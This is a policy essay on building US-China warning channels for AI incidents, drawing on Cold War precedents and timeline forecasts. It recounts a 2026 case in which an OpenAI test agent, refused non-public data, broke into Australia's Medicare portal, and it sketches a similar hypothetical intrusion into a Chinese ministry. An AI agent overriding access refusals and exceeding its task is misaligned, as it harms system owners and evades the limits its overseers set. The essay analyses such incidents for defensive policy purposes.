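Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Whether any of these measures could be ready in time for it depends on how much time is left. People with "short timelines" expect AI that can match top human experts within a few years.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts sharply earlier on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that 2027 will probably bring AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models,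 that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI does more of the work. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of the group's own model, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large was below 4 percent. This is a reason to take the new evidence seriously and not to rely too heavily on the model.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that automated research would speed itself up for long. In a joint interview, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of such runaway acceleration within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

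The earlier cases show what could fit into those years.

| Measure | Interval | Time taken | Same interval from 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria flight-safety rules | First Russian strikes to use | 20 days | 25 December 2026 |
| Seismic stations in Kazakhstan | Proposal to use | 48 days | 22 January 2027 |
| Moscow-Washington hotline | Proposal to use | 261 days | 23 August 2027 |
| Year 2000 warning centre | Russian acceptance to use | About 10 months | October 2027 |
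| INCSEA | Soviet acceptance of talks to signature | 18 months | June 2028 |
| Risk reduction centres | Geneva summit to opening | About 28 months | Spring 2029 |
| Stockholm agreement | Proposal to entry into force | 35 months | November 2029 |
| 1974 treaty on nuclear tests | Signature to entry into force | Over 16 years | 2043 |

If the AI Futures Project is right, only the first four would be ready in time, by the end of 2027. All but the last would be ready years early under Erdil's median forecast. The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is further along because China has already accepted it in principle. The hotline opened 147 days after Moscow accepted it, and at that pace the AI channel would open on 19 February 2027.

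The forecasts matter less for the quick measures than for the slow ones. An AI agent had broken into a foreign government's website by June 2026, so a working warning line would already have been useful, whichever forecast proves right. Pursuing only an agreement that will take until 2029 assumes that Erdil's forecast is right.

### Which features carry over

Both governments now show some fear of AI accidents. Karson and Koh note that the Trump administration moved towards closer oversight of frontier models, including by executive order, after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model. Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Karson and Koh think that roughly equal fear is the best safeguard against one side demanding concessions for taking part. But Washington and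 Beijing have not yet had a scare that both can explain in the same way, as Kennedy and Khrushchev could after the Cuban missile crisis. Shared fear therefore carries over only partly, and an accident that each side blames on the other could weaken it.

Low cost carries over for governments, since two staffed desks and an encrypted link would probably cost about as much as the risk reduction centres did. Companies would pay more, because they would have to review their agents' runs continuously for a warning to arrive in time. To find out what its agents had done, OpenAI's security team had to review "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

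Notifying a rival without revealing secrets is harder with AI than it was with missiles. A launch notice gave away little because the rival's satellites would detect the launch anyway, but satellites can't observe a model being tested on a company's computers. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as the neutrons from a warhead, which any trained expert can repeat. Researchers have no accepted way to examine an AI model and prove what harm it could do. A rival therefore often learns something from an AI notice that it could not have found out for itself and can't easily check.

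How much a government gives away also depends on the subject. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) conclude in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that joint research on verification tools and shared protocols looks fairly safe. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon are much riskier to share, because they draw on sensitive knowledge about the weapons. So this feature carries over to a short accident notice, but not to every exchange that people call AI safety.

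Having a draft ready is a feature that carries over well. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, June 2024) suggested an AI version of the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Karson and Koh list published schemes that could supply a standard form, including the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. Negotiators therefore have existing texts to work from, although Washington had INCSEA to copy in 1998 and still did not get any rules for encounters with China.

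Professional contacts exist, but mostly among researchers rather than the people who would handle an AI incident. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. The naval officers who wrote INCSEA also commanded the ships and ran the yearly reviews, whereas an AI incident would fall to company security engineers and government duty officers, who seldom write papers with colleagues abroad. Scientists could still help at the design stage, as private seismologists did in Kazakhstan in 1986.

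Few of the existing communication lines between Washington and Beijing are worth reusing. Ruhl thought in 2024 that the two governments could either set up a new AI hotline or agree to discuss AI incidents on the lines they had. Karson and Koh prefer a new channel because the existing lines are slow, calls often go unanswered, and the staff lack technical expertise.

Washington can reuse its own half of the risk reduction centres. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department host the American desk, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests models with the leading companies. The Chinese foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI in China. Karson and Koh would put civilians in charge on both sides because military channels are disrupted first when relations worsen.

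### What the Cold War cases did not have to handle

Fujimoto and Benz cite an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that lists three differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Private companies lead AI development, AI is digital and doesn't need a large physical industry to maintain it, and it changes so fast that it may have moved on before negotiators finish. The first difference matters most for a warning system. In 1971 only a government could lose a nuclear weapon, but with AI a duty officer in Washington depends on a company's report.

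An AI incident is also hard to define. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) left the question open in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*, which came out of a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. They suggested separating a dangerous new ability in a model from large-scale misuse of a model. Karson and Koh propose defining an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response.

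That definition keeps minor incidents out of the channel, but it would probably have excluded the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, because the agent took no patient records and did no known damage. A better test for a warning line between rivals may be whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack. That test can cover a harmless intrusion but might exclude a deadly accident inside one country.

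Attribution is difficult even among allies. When the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach to reporters on 24 September, one asked whether the AI had acted on its own or a state was behind it (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The company responsible came from an allied country and had already admitted what happened. A Chinese official who saw only strange commands from American servers would be much quicker to suspect a state.

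Sometimes nobody can clearly separate the machine's role in an incident from the people's. The Berkeley proceedings give the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected the error, but the crew kept to the first identification. The commander of a nearby American ship correctly judged that the plane was civilian, but he thought the system was more likely to be right and said nothing.

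A warning can also embarrass the sender or expose it to attack. If a company reports that its agent broke into a ministry, the rival learns that the model is good at hacking, that the company could not fully control it, and that other systems with the same flaw are vulnerable. Lifland and colleagues forecast that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model, so American officials will worry about anything that points to where the best models are.

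A government that expects AI to settle the contest soon has less reason to protect a relationship that may not matter afterwards. With the invented payoffs used earlier for an arms cap, restraint lasts only if the government gives the time when its rival would react to cheating at least a quarter of the weight it gives today. Suppose a government sees an even chance each year that the race ends, and gives no weight to anything after that. It would then give a time two years away a quarter of today's weight, so the rival would have to catch cheating within two years. If the prize for cheating were 30 instead of 12, as it might be for a decisive lead, the rival would have only about six months.

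That is a serious obstacle to a cap on training AI models. It matters much less for accident warnings, because a government gains no lead when its rival mistakes a runaway agent for an attack.

### An AI agent breaks into a foreign system

Suppose an American company is testing an agent and asks it to compare hospital spending around the world. It is evening in Washington and morning in Beijing. Suppose also that both governments have staffed desks and that American law requires companies to report incidents immediately.

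- **Hour 0.** A statistics server at a Chinese ministry refuses the agent's request. The agent tries other routes and finds one that lets it run commands on the server. Nobody knows yet.
- **Hour 2.** The company's monitoring software flags commands that have nothing to do with the task. An engineer stops the agent and saves the logs.
- **Hour 3.** Ministry staff find an unfamiliar file and trace it to computers in the United States. They know that somebody broke in, and their natural guess is American intelligence.
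- **Hour 5.** The company telephones the American desk with what it knows, which isn't much.
- **Hours 5 to 8.** A CAISI specialist checks the logs, while another official asks the intelligence agencies whether they had any hand in the test.
- **Hour 8.** The American desk sends a first notice. The Chinese duty officer acknowledges it, which takes no opinion and no permission from above.
- **Hour 9.** The Chinese desk finds the right people at the ministry, who compare the notice with their own records. The times and addresses match.
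- **Hour 24.** The Americans send a second notice with technical detail, and answer questions if Beijing has any.

The ministry spends about six hours believing that a state is attacking it. That is uncomfortable, but probably too short for Beijing to decide on a response. The company could also write to the ministry directly, and perhaps should. But the ministry would have little reason to believe a stranger's email, and a company can't speak for the American government.

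The first notice needs only a few facts, and what the sender omits matters as much as what it includes.

| Field | What the notice gives | What the sender leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The company's name and the network addresses the agent used | The model's design and its scores on hacking tests |
| Time | When the access began and ended | How the company's monitoring works |
| Target | The server, and the files the agent read or wrote | Other systems with the same weakness |
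| Method | Which interface let the agent in, so that staff can close it | Working attack code |
| Cause | The agent went beyond its task, and no government ordered this access | Anything about other intrusions |
| Status | Whether the agent has stopped, and when the next notice will come | Guesses about why it happened |

The cause is the most sensitive field in the notice. American intelligence may well be inside other Chinese networks, and might even be inside this one. A broad denial could therefore be false, and Beijing would remember it. The denial should cover only the addresses and times in the notice, which are also all that the ministry can check.

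A government could abuse this form by blaming its own deliberate spying on a rogue AI agent. Launch notices are hard to abuse because a missile's path soon shows where it is going. An AI notice protects less well against such lies, but a lying government would still have to identify the intrusion, help close the hole and give up whatever access it had. Spies would rarely want to do that unless the victim had already caught them. A government that reported several such accidents in a year would probably also stop being believed.

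### What happened in Australia

In the Australian case every stage was slower. Information Age reconstructed the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November 2026. The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the safeguards of the public versions, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It got into the Medicare portal between about four and five in the morning of 19 June, Canberra time (18 June in American accounts). The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

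The July break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI's security team to review old test runs, and by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, the team had recorded it. OpenAI emailed the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing whether the flaw was real after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email and 92 days after the breach.

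The email was a reasonable notice and would have passed most of the tests in the table. OpenAI's team explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". They listed what it had read and written, reported no sign that it had reached patient records, and offered to brief the agency. Albanese complained about the delay and the public mailbox, not the content.

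Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a second-hand account based on OpenAI's statement and reporting by *The Guardian*, reports that OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies full details. The company now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Most organisations would probably have the same instinct, so a reporting rule should set a deadline for the first, incomplete message. The same account reports that Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, twelve days after the email, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier that month. By Marles's account, Altman did not bring up the breach.

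Of those 92 days, 83 passed before anyone in the Australian government had a message to read, so even a perfect communication line between capitals could not have shortened that period. Better monitoring would have shortened the first 54 days, and a legal deadline the next 29. A staffed desk prevents delays like the last nine days, which passed inside the Australian government. Services Australia did have analysts working around the clock, but the email went somewhere else.

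OpenAI has since accepted much of the blame. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) offers to help develop ways for companies and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour by AI, "whether malicious or unintentional". The company also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response team. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Albanese set up a taskforce to consider new laws, and his government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. An ally can get apologies, testimony and a taskforce within weeks, but China could not count on any of that from an American company.

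### Which proposals are worth having

Many of the current proposals were already on the Berkeley workshop's list in 2023. It had crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published reports on each model's abilities and limits, marks that identify AI-generated content, joint exercises to try to make models misbehave, and shared data and tests. The named authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and several American and British research groups, and none worked at a Chinese institution. They deliberately left out cyber risks, which they thought deserved a separate forum, and three years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

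An incident channel is the best of the government proposals. It meets the test that separated the lasting Cold War measures from the others, because a government whose own AI agent has just broken into a rival's ministry wants its message to get through, however angry the two sides are. Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel that is limited to technical facts and leaves blame to other channels. Staff would stay in practice by exchanging regular non-emergency messages. The proposal excludes intrusions that are clearly the work of a state. That makes the channel easier to accept, but in the first hours the receiver often won't know whether a state was behind an intrusion, so the sender has to be free to write first. As on the Moscow-Washington hotline, a message should count even if nobody answers it.

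Ruhl would go further and have each government announce major training runs and new military systems that use AI. The training notices would probably stall. They resemble launch notices, but a rival can't independently see a training run as it can a launch, and a government in a race wants to keep an upcoming, much larger model secret.

Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft have a better precedent in INCSEA. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" on that model, and the researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have argued for one covering the air and the sea. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has also pointed to the 1972 agreement as an example. Crews on both sides could see whether a drone kept to agreed distances and signals. But Beijing's main objection to rules for crewed ships and aircraft,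 that they would make American patrols near its coast safer, applies at least as strongly to drones. A rule that operators must report a lost drone is more likely to win agreement than a full code of conduct. Ruhl imagines an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, in which case Washington would need to tell Beijing that the drone's actions were unintended.

No one has agreed on an equivalent of INCSEA for software agents yet, but the basic rules would be simple. Companies could attach a signed label to their agents' requests, much as a ship flies a flag, and include a contact who answers at any hour. They could also require an agent to stop when a system refuses it access. Albanese said the OpenAI agent "didn't accept no for an answer". Spies would not label their agents, but defenders could then treat unlabelled intruders with more suspicion and labelled ones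 with less. The rules would have to cover internal tests, because the Medicare agent came from one.

Sharing testing methods is promising if rivals choose carefully what to share. The Berkeley group argued that research on making models safer is separate from research on making them more capable, so rivals can share the first without the second. Bucknall and colleagues think the two are harder to separate. They cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made models both better behaved and more useful. The United States set a good precedent for selective sharing in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapon worked. Similarly,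 a method for checking whether an AI agent stays within its permissions is safer to share than a set of test questions about making nerve gas.

Exchanges between companies could start fastest, since they need no diplomats. The Berkeley proceedings suggest that incident sharing could begin as an informal meeting between laboratories that already know each other. Non-disclosure agreements, anonymised reports or a trusted third party could protect trade secrets. A permanent body could later work like the computer emergency response teams that many countries have. At the time, the public databases of AI incidents consisted mainly of news reports, so they largely missed incidents journalists had not found.

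In 2026 American antitrust law was an obstacle to safety talks between AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow waiver for such talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

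The dispute matters less for incident reports than for a joint slowdown. A company that warns a competitor about a past breach isn't agreeing on prices, output or release dates, so written guidance would probably be enough to reassure its lawyers. Companies that agreed to slow down together would be doing roughly what the plaintiffs allege, and would need a waiver or a government order. Exchanges between American and Chinese companies are harder still, now that the US government accuses several Chinese developers of copying American models. For now, these companies will probably have to share facts about accidents through their governments.

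### Do small measures get in the way of binding limits?

Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which goes much further than a warning line. They think the companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that using an unsafe one to build its own successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. On this view, an incident channel is mostly a distraction, because it is for reporting accidents that somebody noticed and stopped, and the main danger is an accident that nobody can stop.

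Such measures can also give false comfort. Leaders can announce a channel, take credit for acting on AI and do nothing more. The few officials who understand both the technology and the diplomacy can spend a year on contact points and message formats while the models improve.

Shoker and colleagues reply that confidence-building measures supplement formal rules, and that small measures can grow into binding ones. Fujimoto and Benz add that the time for AI arms control may not have come, since governments are still working out what they want from the technology. Gradual growth offers little reassurance on short timelines, because Europe took eleven years to get from voluntary notices at Helsinki to inspections at Stockholm, and the AI Futures Project thinks there may be one year available.

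The better reply is that a binding limit would need most of the same parts. If the two governments agreed to pause large training runs, each would need to ask the other about suspicious activity, send warnings when a company broke the rules, and have a legal right to find out what its own companies were doing. Karson and Koh admit that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, but they want work on the channel to start anyway because mature systems may take too long to develop. A reporting law written for the channel would also serve a pause, and opening the channel without such a law would give false reassurance.

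A channel would also displace little at the moment. Trump has been reluctant to accept even guardrails, and Erdil, who expects longer timelines, thinks it is too early to pause. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be needed. A working channel would help a little with that, but one set up with nobody to answer it would do some harm.
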